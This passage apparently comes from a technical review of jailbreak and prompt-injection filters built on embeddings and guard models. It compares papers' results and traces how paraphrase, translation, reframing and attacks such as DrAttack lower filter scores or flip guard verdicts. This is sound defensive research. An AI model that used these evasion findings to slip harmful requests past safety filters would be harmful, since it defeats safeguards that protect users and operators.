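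The choice of harmless prompts seems to matter as much as the method. The mixed dataset uses the same 1,405 jailbreaks as Jailbreak LLMs but takes its harmless prompts from the Jailbreak Classification set. With that change, CoCoTen's F1 rises from 0.69 to 0.89 and BERT's from 0.65 to 0.94. Kadali and Papalexakis attribute the low scores to redundant prompts in Jailbreak LLMs. Another possibility is that harmless prompts from a different collection differ from the jailbreaks in style, which would give a classifier an easy clue unrelated to harm.

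### How a sentence encoder makes one vector

A sentence encoder first splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rare word such as "billfold" can be split into pieces that are in the encoder's vocabulary, so the encoder can still use the word, whereas LSA discards it. Each token starts with a fixed vector. A series of layers then recalculates each token's vector by mixing in the vectors of the other tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves, so "swipe" gets different vectors in different sentences.

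To get one vector for the whole request, many encoders average the token vectors, a step known as mean pooling. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, write it as

$$\mathbf{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the final vector of token *i* and *n* is the number of tokens. Other encoders use the final vector of a special token instead. The filter usually then divides **e** by its own length. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2cos, so distance and cosine similarity rank stored prompts in the same order.

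Averaging token vectors can hide a short harmful passage in a long request. Suppose that 10 tokens of a request have vectors that point in the same direction as a stored harmful prompt, and another 90 have vectors at a right angle to it. The average then has a cosine of only 0.11 with the stored prompt. With 10 tokens of each kind, it would be 0.71. Real figures should be less extreme, because the layers mix the tokens' vectors before the averaging. Still, a filter may do better if it also embeds long requests in parts.

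Which texts an encoder places close together depends on how developers trained it. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, explain that training may place similar texts close together or, with a different objective, place questions close to their answers. Neither objective refers to harm, so a general-purpose encoder may place a question about a lost wallet close to one about stealing a wallet. It can also place a sentence close to its negation.

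### Databases of stored prompts

The simplest filters with sentence encoders need only a store of known harmful prompts. *Mitigating adversarial manipulation in LLMs* (Pingua et al., 2024) uses two databases, one of 666 jailbreak prompts and one of 390 harmful questions. The filter checks the user's question and the system prompt separately, because an attacker may put the jailbreak in one and the question in the other. If both match, it replaces the system prompt with a safe one and sets the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. The encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, cuts off any text after 384 tokens, or about 280 words, so the filter does not check the rest of a long prompt.

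The filter caught 188 of 190 harmful questions and wrongly flagged 3 of 50 harmless ones. These results are good, but they are weak evidence of how the filter would handle new requests, because the test questions came from the same source as the stored ones. Pingua et al. also report an attack success rate of 2.08%, lower than those of four other defences. That rate equals 5 errors in 240 questions, so it apparently counts the three wrongly flagged harmless questions as successful attacks. The filter missed 1.05% of the harmful questions. Neither rate measures how often the language model gave a harmful answer.

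Comparing a prompt with stored prompts can also be the first of several checks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) scores a prompt by its three most similar stored jailbreaks, so a single odd entry matters less. Prompts that don't match closely go to a second check, which compares them with descriptions of known jailbreak strategies. The system also compares the model's answers with stored answers to successful jailbreaks.

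According to *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, stored-prompt filters work in any language. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) tested this with a much larger store, which they call a codebook. They started with 15,237 English prompts labelled unsafe in a public dataset, removed duplicates and malformed entries, and kept the 13,811 that at least one of two guard models also judged unsafe. The filter embeds each request with BGE-M3, a multilingual encoder, and blocks it if its cosine similarity with any stored prompt reaches a threshold.

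For requests in English, the results varied greatly between four benchmarks. Two consist mainly of prompt injections (texts that try to override the operator's instructions), and the other two contain more varied harmful requests. The table shows recall with false positives limited to 1%, and the approximate threshold this limit required.

| Benchmark | Main content | AUC | Recall | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
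| prompt-injection-safety | injections, same dataset as the store | 0.83 | 25.6% | 0.79 |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | injections | 0.99 | 91.9% | 0.60 |
| JailbreakBench | varied harmful requests | 0.62 or 0.72 | 23.0% | 0.79 |
| Aegis 2.0 | varied unsafe content | 0.62 | 3.3% | 0.78 |

The paper gives both AUC values for JailbreakBench. On the second benchmark, machine translation into Russian, Chinese or Arabic reduced recall to between 78.5% and 87.7%. An English store can therefore catch translated attacks, at least where it already catches the English originals.

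Alanova and colleagues attribute the weak results to distribution shift, a difference between the data a filter was built on and the data it is used on. They say the filter recognises stock attack templates but not more varied requests. This explanation fits the last two rows but not the first, where recall was only 25.6% even though the stored prompts came from the same dataset. The thresholds suggest a different explanation. On the second benchmark, a threshold of 0.60 was high enough to let nearly all harmless prompts through. On the others, some harmless prompts had cosines of almost 0.8 with a stored prompt, and a threshold high enough to allow them also allowed most of the harmful ones.

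They also sent the unsafe prompts to three language models and found that the filter cut successful jailbreaks on the first benchmark by an average of 96.2%. This looks much better than the result at 1% false positives, but it probably comes from a setting that allows more of them. In one run, with prompts in Russian, 5 jailbreaks succeeded, which was 62.5% of the prompts that got past the filter. So only 8 of 500 unsafe prompts got through, whereas the filter limited to 1% false positives would have missed more than three quarters of them. An operator shouldn't expect a 96.2% reduction in jailbreaks and a 1% false positive rate from the same threshold.

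Enlarging the store can increase false positives as well as recall. When Alanova and colleagues increased the codebook from a quarter of its entries to all of them, recall on English prompts from the first benchmark rose from 94.8% to 98.1%, but the false positive rate rose from 63.2% to 80.1%. Under the highest-similarity rule, a new entry can raise a request's score but never lower it, so the operator has to recheck the threshold after each addition.

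### What a trained classifier adds

With embeddings, as with word counts, similarity to harmful examples can't count anything as evidence of harmlessness. Suppose an encoder produced just two coordinates, one for theft and one for wallets, and gave "How do I steal a wallet?" the vector (0.6, 0.8) and "How do I clean a wallet?" the vector (0, 1). With invented vectors for three new requests, the cosines are:

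| Request | Vector | Cosine with stealing | Cosine with cleaning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the way to swipe a billfold? | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| How do I steal a bike? | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Where did I leave my wallet? | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |

If the filter uses only the harmful example, any threshold that blocks the bike question also blocks the lost wallet request. Subtracting the cosine with the harmless example lets a threshold separate the two. The difference equals 0.6 times the theft coordinate minus 0.2 times the wallet coordinate, so it is a linear classifier whose weights come from only two examples. Training would set the weights from all the labelled requests and might give the wallet coordinate no weight. If the encoder gave the stolen and lost wallet requests the same vector, no classifier using that embedding could separate them.

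To measure how much the classifier contributes, an experiment has to keep the vectors fixed and change only the classification rule. Galinkin and Sablotny did this with 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks, training on 80% of them and testing on the rest. With vectors from the NV-Embed encoder, copying the label of the nearest stored prompt gave an F1 of 0.793, and using ten neighbours gave 0.754. The best classifier on the same vectors, a small neural network, got 0.824. Training therefore added about 0.03 to the F1 of the nearest-prompt rule. It reduced the false positive rate from 3.1% to 2.4%, but the share of missed jailbreaks rose slightly, from 12.0% to 13.1%.

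Training improved F1 slightly more in the experiments of Ahmed and colleagues, who gave the same embeddings to seven classifiers. F1 was 0.908 for the nearest-neighbour method with five neighbours, 0.942 for logistic regression (a linear classifier), and 0.955 for the best classifier, which combines many small decision trees. Here the nearest-neighbour method had the highest precision, 96.3%, but its recall was only 86.0%, compared with 95.9% for the best classifier. Training therefore improved F1 in both studies, but it reduced the number of missed attacks in this one and the number of false positives in the other.

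These comparisons understate what labels contribute, because the nearest-neighbour methods could also draw on thousands of labelled harmless prompts, while Alanova and colleagues had only harmful ones. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, blurs a similar distinction by grouping nearest-neighbour methods with trained decision trees as text-based classifiers.

The trained classifiers can also be faster than the nearest-neighbour method, which has to compare each prompt with the stored ones. The quickest version of Reflex-Guard takes 37.6 milliseconds to embed and classify a prompt, and the embedding accounts for 35.3 of those. In a test of the full process, logistic regression averaged 53 milliseconds per prompt and the nearest-neighbour method averaged 89.

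A filter's performance on unfamiliar prompts is harder to predict. Galinkin and Sablotny trained random forests on vectors from two other encoders, Snowflake and NVE5, and got almost the same F1 on their own test set, 0.833 and 0.824. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks from places like Reddit and Discord, the scores were 0.960 and 0.619. On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, they fell to 0.283 and 0.333, and the Snowflake version missed 81% of the jailbreaks. Prompt Guard, a small model that Meta fine-tuned to detect such attacks, scored 0.529 on the same dataset.

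Galinkin and Sablotny consider JailbreakHub the most realistic of the three datasets. But JailbreakHub and most of their training data come from the same research group's collection, so the filter's score of 0.960 may partly reflect familiar prompts. ToxicChat is probably a better guide to how the filter would handle new prompts.

### An attack below the threshold

Reflex-Guard shows how a filter can do well on average and still miss one kind of attack completely. Ahmed and colleagues assembled 30,568 prompts, 15,568 of them harmful. They trained on 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-team collection, which people wrote to test a model's safety, and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval. The harmful test prompts came from three other sources, but the harmless test prompts also came from AlpacaEval, so a classifier could have done well partly by learning what AlpacaEval prompts look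 like.

The headline figures, a recall of 95.9% and a delay of 37.6 milliseconds, come from two different classifiers. The one with 95.9% recall takes about 45 milliseconds, and the one that takes 37.6 milliseconds has a recall of 95.8%, so the distinction makes little practical difference.

Three further tests used attacks that were absent from training. The filter blocked all 60 prompts that added strings of meaningless characters to a harmful request. It also blocked all 100 encoded prompts when a separate step decoded them first, but only 7% without that step. The third attack, DrAttack, breaks a harmful request into parts and places them in a harmless-looking template. The filter caught none of the 60 DrAttack prompts at its normal threshold of 0.25, and the classifier gave them an average probability of harm of 0.05.

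Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 catches all 60 without flagging any of the 2,000 harmless test prompts, since none of these scores above 0.027. This is inconsistent with their other results. At a threshold of 0.25, the classifier had a precision of 95.2% and a recall of 95.9% on 2,568 harmful test prompts, which implies about 120 false positives, or 6% of the harmless prompts. Every prompt that scores above 0.25 also scores above 0.03, so the lower threshold must flag at least as many. The paper also reports that most DrAttack prompts score between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them.

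The filter appears to miss DrAttack at its normal setting, and it is unknown how many harmless requests would be blocked at a threshold low enough to catch it. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the lower threshold only for prompts with a suspicious structure, such as a claim to be doing research. Many honest users also say they are doing research, so an operator would need to measure how many of their requests the lower threshold blocks. Ahmed and colleagues list paraphrase attacks among those they have yet to test.

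### Training the encoder instead

Labels can change the embedding itself, after which a very simple rule may be enough. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, fine-tune a sentence encoder on pairs of labelled texts. If two texts have the same label, training pulls their vectors together, and if one is harmful and the other harmless, it pushes them apart. The loss that training reduces is

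$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{p}\sum_{n} e^{\lambda(s_n - s_p)}\Big)$$

where $s_p$ is the cosine of a pair with the same label, $s_n$ is the cosine of a pair with different labels, and λ controls how strongly differences count. In the invented example, stealing a wallet has a cosine of 0.6 with stealing a bike and 0.8 with having lost a wallet. With λ = 20, these two pairs give a loss of 4.02. If training reversed the cosines, the loss would be 0.02. Training therefore pushes the encoder to group requests by harm rather than by topic.

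After this, Qiu and Li cluster the harmful and harmless texts separately into between 4 and 12 groups each. The centres of these groups are the prototypes. Using several per class avoids the problem of a single average that lands between clusters. The filter measures the distance from a request to the nearest harmful prototype, $d_h$, and to the nearest harmless one, $d_b$, and blocks it if $d_b - d_h$ is large enough. (The paper first converts the distances into a probability, which leads to the same decision.)

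Qiu and Li compared this rule with a linear classifier on the same fine-tuned vectors, using four datasets. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain single prompts, BeaverTailsQA contains questions with answers, and TomGibbs contains attacks that can span several turns of a conversation. The last column shows the prototype rule's accuracy with the original encoder, calculated by subtracting the reported fine-tuning gains.

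| Dataset | Linear classifier | Prototypes | Prototypes, original encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 94.4% | 94.1% | 79.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 95.5% | 95.2% | 78.7% |
| BeaverTailsQA | 82.2% | 80.5% | 71.3% |
| TomGibbs | 95.3% | 89.7% | 71.8% |

The prototypes come within 0.3 percentage points of the classifier on the first two datasets and 1.8 on the third. On TomGibbs, with attacks written as complete prompts, they are 5.6 points behind, although they were a point ahead at an earlier stage of the encoder's training. Fine-tuning the encoder makes a much bigger difference than the choice of rule, adding 9 to 18 points for the prototypes and 4 to 13 for the classifier. Since the classifier gained less, its lead must have been larger before fine-tuning, at least 2.5 points on WildGuardMix and 4.2 on WildJailbreak.

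A filter can work without a trained classifier if the encoder has already learned from the labels. This saves some labelling. On WildGuardMix, the prototype method used 15,846 labelled examples and the classifier used 51,846, because Qiu and Li set aside 36,000 of them to train it. They didn't test whether the classifier needed that many.

*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) passes a prompt through part of a guard model and feeds the vector from one layer to a linear classifier. The guard model's weights stay fixed, so only the classifier needs training, and the filter doesn't have to wait for the guard model to generate a verdict. But the guard model's developers had already trained it to recognise unsafe requests, so a good result wouldn't show that a general-purpose embedding contains the same information.

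Making groups of harmful texts more distinct from each other doesn't necessarily make a filter more accurate. In a second stage of training, Qiu and Li also pushed these groups apart. On WildGuardMix the groups became much more distinct, but the gap between harmful and harmless texts shrank, and the prototype rule's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.2%. A filter only has to separate theft from harmless questions, and training it to separate theft from fraud as well may make that harder.

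An adapted encoder also transfers poorly to other datasets. Qiu and Li built filters on each dataset and tested them on the other three. Average accuracy was 68.0% for prototypes and 66.1% for the classifier, excluding transfers between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which share some prompts. Part of the drop may come from differences in labelling, since BeaverTailsQA labels apply to a question and its answer together, while labels in the other datasets apply to what the user wrote. Across all transfers, prototypes had a lower false positive rate than the classifier (32.6% against 47.3%) but missed more harmful texts (26.1% against 16.7%).

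The threshold can fail even within one dataset. For TomGibbs, Qiu and Li chose thresholds on complete prompts and then applied the filters turn by turn, blocking a conversation if any turn scored too high. The classifier blocked every conversation, including the harmless ones. The prototype rule, which was given the conversation so far at each turn, blocked 22% of the harmless conversations and missed 4% of the harmful ones. But it also blocked every conversation when it used the encoder from the end of the first training stage, and at one later checkpoint the classifier did better than the prototype rule. Operators who filter conversations should therefore set the threshold on conversations, and set it again whenever the encoder changes.

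## What paraphrase does to a filter's verdict

Rewording a request often changes its score, sometimes enough to cross the filter's threshold, even when the correct verdict stays the same. The size of the change depends on the kind of rewording and on how the filter builds its vectors.

### Four kinds of rewording

"What is the way to swipe a billfold?" replaces "steal" and "wallet" in "How do I steal a wallet?" with synonyms and changes the sentence structure. The table compares the original question with versions that make these changes one at a time and then together. The TF-IDF column uses the invented log of 10,000 requests, with "swipe" and "billfold" each assumed to occur in 10 of them, "way" in 1,000 and the other new words in 5,000 each. The LSA column uses two dimensions and the toy corpus of "steal wallet", "swipe wallet" and "bake recipe".

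| Change | Request | Raw counts | TF-IDF | LSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | How do I swipe a billfold? | 0.667 | 0.023 | 1 |
| Structure | What is the way to steal a wallet? | 0.433 | 0.942 | 1 |
| Both | What is the way to swipe a billfold? | 0.144 | 0.006 | 1 |

With raw counts, the new structure lowers the similarity more than the synonyms do, because "how", "do" and "I" count as much as "steal". The new structure barely affects TF-IDF similarity, but the synonyms replace the two words that carry nearly all the weight. Lowering the threshold can't fix this, because "How do I sell a bike?" has a TF-IDF similarity of 0.034 with the wallet question, and any threshold low enough to catch the synonym version would block the bike question too.

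LSA handles both changes here only because "swipe" appears next to "wallet" in the corpus. If the corpus had "swipe card" instead of "swipe wallet", no document would connect "swipe" with "steal", and their cosine would be 0 once LSA kept a dimension for each of the three topics. The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because the same space gives a 1 to the request from the person who has lost a wallet.

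A sentence encoder trained to place texts of similar meaning close together should be fairly insensitive to both changes, but an operator has to measure this because it can't be calculated by hand.

A third kind of rewording changes the register or the language. Slang and legalese bring in unfamiliar words, which are hard for both word counts and LSA. Translation usually removes all shared words. "Comment voler un portefeuille ?" has a word-count cosine of 0 with the English question, and an LSA space built from English text has no row for any of its words. A multilingual encoder can still place the two questions close together.

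Reframing a request adds new material, which lowers its similarity to the original. Suppose someone puts the wallet question, word for word, inside a request for a short story, which adds ten new words with a TF-IDF weight of 2 each. The similarity falls from 1 to 0.50. With fifty such words it falls to 0.25. LSA vectors and sentence embeddings also move towards the topic of the added text. But reframing can change the right verdict, so a lower score isn't always a mistake.

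### Similarity filters on reworded requests

To measure the effect of rewording, an evaluator has to run the same filter on both the original and the reworded requests. Testing only the reworded ones can be misleading. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), two prompt-injection detectors caught only about 21% of a set of paraphrased requests, which at first looked like a limit that both shared. But the requests were plainly harmful questions with no prompt injection in them, so the detectors would probably have missed the originals too.

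*GuardrailAgent* provides the most direct test of synonyms. Its first check compares a prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreaks. A language model replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts for up to 20 rounds, stopping as soon as a prompt's similarity score was below the threshold, which happened for 232 prompts (16.1%). The synonyms probably weren't responsible for all of these, because 6.9% of the prompts got past all the input checks before any rewording and so must have already scored below the threshold. Synonyms could therefore have pushed at most about 9% of the prompts below it.

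Most of the 232 prompts then failed a later check. Only 3.3% of the 1,440 got past every input check, and 1.4% drew a harmful answer from the model, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts. The replacements may have damaged whatever made the prompts work, and the paper doesn't mention checking whether the prompts kept their meaning.

This is a good result for embeddings, since the rewording continued until it succeeded or ran out of rounds. But the result may not carry over to short requests. Jailbreaks often follow long templates that stay recognisable after many substitutions, whereas the wallet question has only two words that matter.

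Alanova and colleagues ran the same prompts through their filter in four languages, translating them with M2M100, a fairly small open model, and with Google Translate. The table gives results for the first benchmark with the full English store, apparently all at one threshold.

| Language | Recall, M2M100 | False positives, M2M100 | Recall, Google | False positives, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
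| Russian | 81.6% | 43.9% | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Chinese | 78.0% | 37.9% | 88.6% | 52.4% |
| Arabic | 69.9% | 29.0% | 83.5% | 45.8% |

With the same store, the English originals had a recall of 98.1% and a false positive rate of 80.1%, so translation lowered the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts. The AUC fell much less, from 0.83 to between 0.77 and 0.81. Most of the lost recall comes from the general drop in scores, so a separate threshold for each language would recover much of it. With thresholds that allow roughly 1% false positives in each language (0.79 for English and 0.73 to 0.75 for the translations), translation lowered the filter's already poor recall by only 2.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

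There is less evidence about reframing, and none of it comes from a pure similarity filter. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) compares a chat model's internal vectors for 60 harmless prompts, 60 harmful ones and 60 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks lie between the other two groups in the final layer, but closer to the harmful prompts in an early layer. This suggests that the choice of layer matters for a filter that uses such vectors. But the sample is small, and the jailbreaks include both reframings and prompts with added meaningless characters.

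Filters may also learn to recognize the framing around a harmful request instead of the request itself. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tests a BERT classifier on one type of jailbreak left out of its training data. The results indicate that detection will probably drop for some unseen types, depending on how closely they resemble the types in the training data. The paper also finds that jailbreaks commonly refer to company policy and to the developer's aims for the model. A reframing that mentions neither would give a classifier fewer cues.

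### Label flips in guard models

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), the most detailed study of paraphrase, tests guard models on answers instead of requests. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. The same model then rephrased each answer, with instructions to keep its meaning and tone, and judged which versions had kept its meaning.

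Using one small model for all three jobs is a weakness. Pinneri and Louizos tested the judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When it accepted a pair as equivalent, it was right 64% of the time. Accepting only its most confident verdicts raised this to 92%, but it then recognised only 6.5% of the true paraphrases. Most of the test pairs weren't paraphrases, which makes the test harsher than the real task. If four fifths of the generated versions were true paraphrases, the 64% would rise to about 96% with the same error rates.

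Each guard model gives an answer a safety score from 0 to 1 and classifies it as safe if the score is at least 0.5. The label flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase reverses the verdict. Pinneri and Louizos calculate it separately for answers whose original score is confidently unsafe (0.25 or lower), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 or higher). The last two columns show the average of the three rates before and after the training described below.

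| Guard model | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Safe | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% | 44.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% | 50.9% | 18.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% | 27.9% | 9.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% | 29.8% | 15.7% |
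| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% | 35.0% | 6.5% |

Flips are expected among ambiguous answers, where a small change in score is enough to change the verdict. Flips among confidently unsafe answers are more worrying, since each one means that a harmful text can get through when reworded. But these rates seem to be based on very few answers, because they fit fractions such as 3 out of 4, 3 out of 5 and 5 out of 14.

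The averages are also easy to misread. For the larger Llama Guard 3, 44.5% is the plain mean of three groups' flip rates (50.0%, 83.3% and 0.25%), however many answers each group contains. If 980 of 1,000 answers were in the confidently safe group, which has the 0.25% rate, and the other two groups had 10 each, only 1.6% of all answers would flip. The rate also depends on how many paraphrases the evaluator tries. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of reversing the verdict, the flip rate would be 5% with one paraphrase and 40% with ten.

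A smaller, handwritten set of paraphrases avoids the doubts about the judge. Pinneri and Louizos worded a refusal in different ways and used the larger Llama Guard 3 to score each version as a response to many prompts. "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" had an average safety score of 0.976, but for at least one prompt it scored 0.99 lower than the standard refusal. The model was clearly wrong there, because a refusal is about as harmless as an answer can be.

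### Training for consistency

To reduce the flips, Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned each guard model to give all versions of an answer the same score. For *n* versions with scores $p_i$, training reduces the average distance from a common target $\hat{p}$:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i - \hat{p}|$$

This needs no human labels, but the result depends on the target. Suppose five versions score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. Training toward their mean, 0.55, would teach the model to call all five safe, although it had called three of them unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos instead convert the scores to log-odds and choose the target according to which way they are skewed. If a few versions score much higher than the rest, as here, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.3. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th.

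A low flip rate isn't enough, because a model that calls everything safe never flips. In their comparison of targets, training towards the mean gave fewer flips among ambiguous answers than the skew-based target did, but it pushed scores upwards and reduced accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers labelled by people. Some models no longer rated any answer confidently unsafe. With the skew-based target, accuracy rose for five of the six models, for example from 72.5% to 74.5% for the larger Llama Guard 3. Both ShieldGemma models became more consistent but remained below 50% accuracy, so the added consistency is of little use.

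The skew-based target can still reinforce mistakes. If a guard model misclassifies most versions of a harmful answer as safe, the few correct scores look like outliers, and training moves them towards the wrong verdict.

Comparing the groups before and after training is also tricky, because a model's new scores can move answers from one group to another. For example, Pinneri and Louizos report that temperature scaling, which makes a model's scores more or less extreme, cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous answers from 50% to 3%. But they also prove that it can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so the improvement must come entirely from sorting the answers into different groups.

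They then tested the models on styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate talk.

| Guard model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Safe, before | Safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58.3% | 37.0% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 84.9% | 27.3% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 20.0% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 27.3% | 16.7% | 49.4% | 30.3% |
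| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42.3% | 18.2% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 54.6% | 25.0% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

Changes of register reversed far more verdicts than ordinary paraphrase did. Before training, the larger Granite Guardian reversed its verdict on 0.06% of confidently safe answers under ordinary paraphrase and on 18.9% in the new styles. Training reduced reversals among confidently unsafe answers for every model, but increased them among confidently safe answers for three of the six. If most answers are confidently safe, as seems likely, those three models may have become less consistent overall in the new styles.

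None of this measures how guard models respond to reworded requests. The nearest evidence comes from *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models as guards on 6,795 harmful requests. The study left the requests unchanged but added harmless Wikipedia passages, as a system that looks up documents for the user would. The models reversed between 3% and 24% of their verdicts, averaging 10.9%. On average, 72% of the reversals turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A single passage had a marked effect, and further passages added little.

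### Rewriting the request as a defence

Rewording can also help the defender. A jailbreak often depends on its exact wording or setting, so rewriting requests may disable a jailbreak while leaving honest requests usable. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a defence called SemanticSmooth, which makes ten copies of a request and has the language model transform each one. The seven possible transformations are correcting the spelling, changing the tense, replacing words with synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. The model answers all ten versions, and a second model judges whether each answer is a refusal. SemanticSmooth then returns one of the answers that agree with the majority.

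A vote amplifies whatever the model tends to do. If the model refuses each of the ten versions independently with a probability of 0.7, at least six of the answers are refusals 85% of the time. If the probability is 0.3, this happens only 5% of the time. Voting therefore helps against harmful requests only if the rewriting has already made a refusal more likely than not. For honest requests, voting helps by removing occasional refusals.

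Ji and colleagues tested the method on 150 harmful tasks. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against Vicuna-13B, an open model, when the attacker prepared them without the defence in place. In the last column, a small trained network chooses the transformations for each request. The bottom row shows ordinary usefulness, measured by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a baseline model's.

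| | No defence | Paraphrase only | Summary only | Chosen per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added meaningless characters | 97.3% | 15.3% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Reframings by another model | 93.7% | 44.0% | 26.7% | 22.0% |
| Prompts found by random search | 94.7% | 52.7% | 32.0% | 28.7% |
| Collected hand-written jailbreaks | 42.7% | 19.3% | 14.0% | 10.0% |
| Answers preferred (usefulness) | 86.9% | 76.0% | 63.1% | 84.4% |

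Paraphrasing works well against meaningless characters but much less well against reframing, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the frame, while a summary can drop it. Ji and colleagues give this as the reason summarising works better, though the summary in their example still mentions the fictional story. Dropping the frame can also harm legitimate requests. If a novelist asks about a theft in a story, a summary that keeps only the theft removes what made the request acceptable. Summarising alone had the lowest usefulness of the four methods.

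Choosing the transformations for each request avoids most of that loss. The network learned from examples of the first two kinds of attack, so those rows may somewhat overstate its performance, but it also had the lowest attack success rates for the two kinds it hadn't seen.

The defence is weaker when the attacker develops the attack against the defended model. Reframings then succeeded 36.0% of the time with the chosen transformations, 67.3% with paraphrasing alone and 74.7% with no defence. The undefended figure should match the 93.7% in the table but doesn't, so the two tests aren't fully comparable. Paraphrasing alone therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

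The defence also takes more computation, because each request needs ten rewritings, ten answers and ten judgements instead of one answer. On one graphics processor, the average time rose from 0.71 to 51.4 seconds. With four working in parallel, it rose from 0.24 to 3.4 seconds. Four processors alone shouldn't make the defence 15 times faster, so the two set-ups probably differ in some other way. A similarity filter could use the same idea with less computation by scoring several rewritings of a request without answering any of them, but Ji and colleagues didn't test this.

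### Lowering the threshold

The simplest response to missed paraphrases is to lower the threshold. Alanova and colleagues report that, on English prompts, their filter's higher thresholds allow about 1% false positives, while the lower ones balance false positives and false negatives.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | 0.790 | 27.2% | 1.3% |
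| | 0.725 | 78.0% | 28.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.790 | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| | 0.714 | 41.0% | 17.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.780 | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| | 0.619 | 49.9% | 29.3% |

On the first benchmark, lowering the threshold by 0.065 nearly triples recall and multiplies the false positives by more than 20. Suppose an operator receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and they score like the prompts in this benchmark. The lower threshold would catch about 51 more harmful requests and block about 2,680 more harmless ones, or roughly 53 for each extra harmful request caught. The remaining benchmark, safe-guard-prompt-injection, is the exception because nearly all its harmless prompts score below 0.60.

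Trained classifiers have the same problem. In *PromptShield* (2025), Meta's Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of prompt injections at its default threshold, with a false positive rate of 2.9%. At a stricter threshold that kept false positives to 1%, it caught 12.8%.

An operator can also set a filter to recognize particular synonyms, but this too makes more harmless requests look suspicious. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that a new detector, which appears to match groups of synonyms, raised false positives from 3 to 13 out of 339 harmless prompts. The planned fixes include raising the threshold and giving less weight to the group that contains "show" and "reveal". Both words are common in honest requests, so treating them as equivalent makes many of those requests look suspicious.

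Some false positives come from the store instead of the threshold. *GuardrailAgent* wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. One was a request for a day's itinerary in Rome, and its closest match in the store was a request to plan an adventure trip, with advice on gear and safety. That entry came from a public collection of jailbreaks, but the published extract contains nothing harmful. Lowering the threshold lets such an entry block a wider range of travel questions, so an operator should look for entries like this first.

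## Why word order is lost

"How can a parent track a stalker?" and "How can a stalker track a parent?" use the same seven words, but under most policies the filter should allow the first and block the second. No filter built on word counts, including LSA, can tell them apart. Sentence encoders can, but they often still give such pairs a high cosine similarity.

### Two requests with one vector

Give each word *v* in the vocabulary a vector $\mathbf{e}_v$ with a 1 in that word's coordinate and a 0 everywhere else. The bag-of-words vector of a request with the words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ is then a sum:

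$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{e}_{w_i}$$

Reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change it, so every ordering of the words gives the same **x**. For both tracking requests, **x** has a 2 for "a" and a 1 for each of "how", "can", "parent", "track" and "stalker". TF-IDF and entropy weights depend only on counts, so they change both vectors in the same way. LSA then applies the same linear map to both, so the two requests get the same LSA vector whatever the corpus and however many dimensions LSA keeps. Averaging word2vec vectors also gives both requests the same vector.

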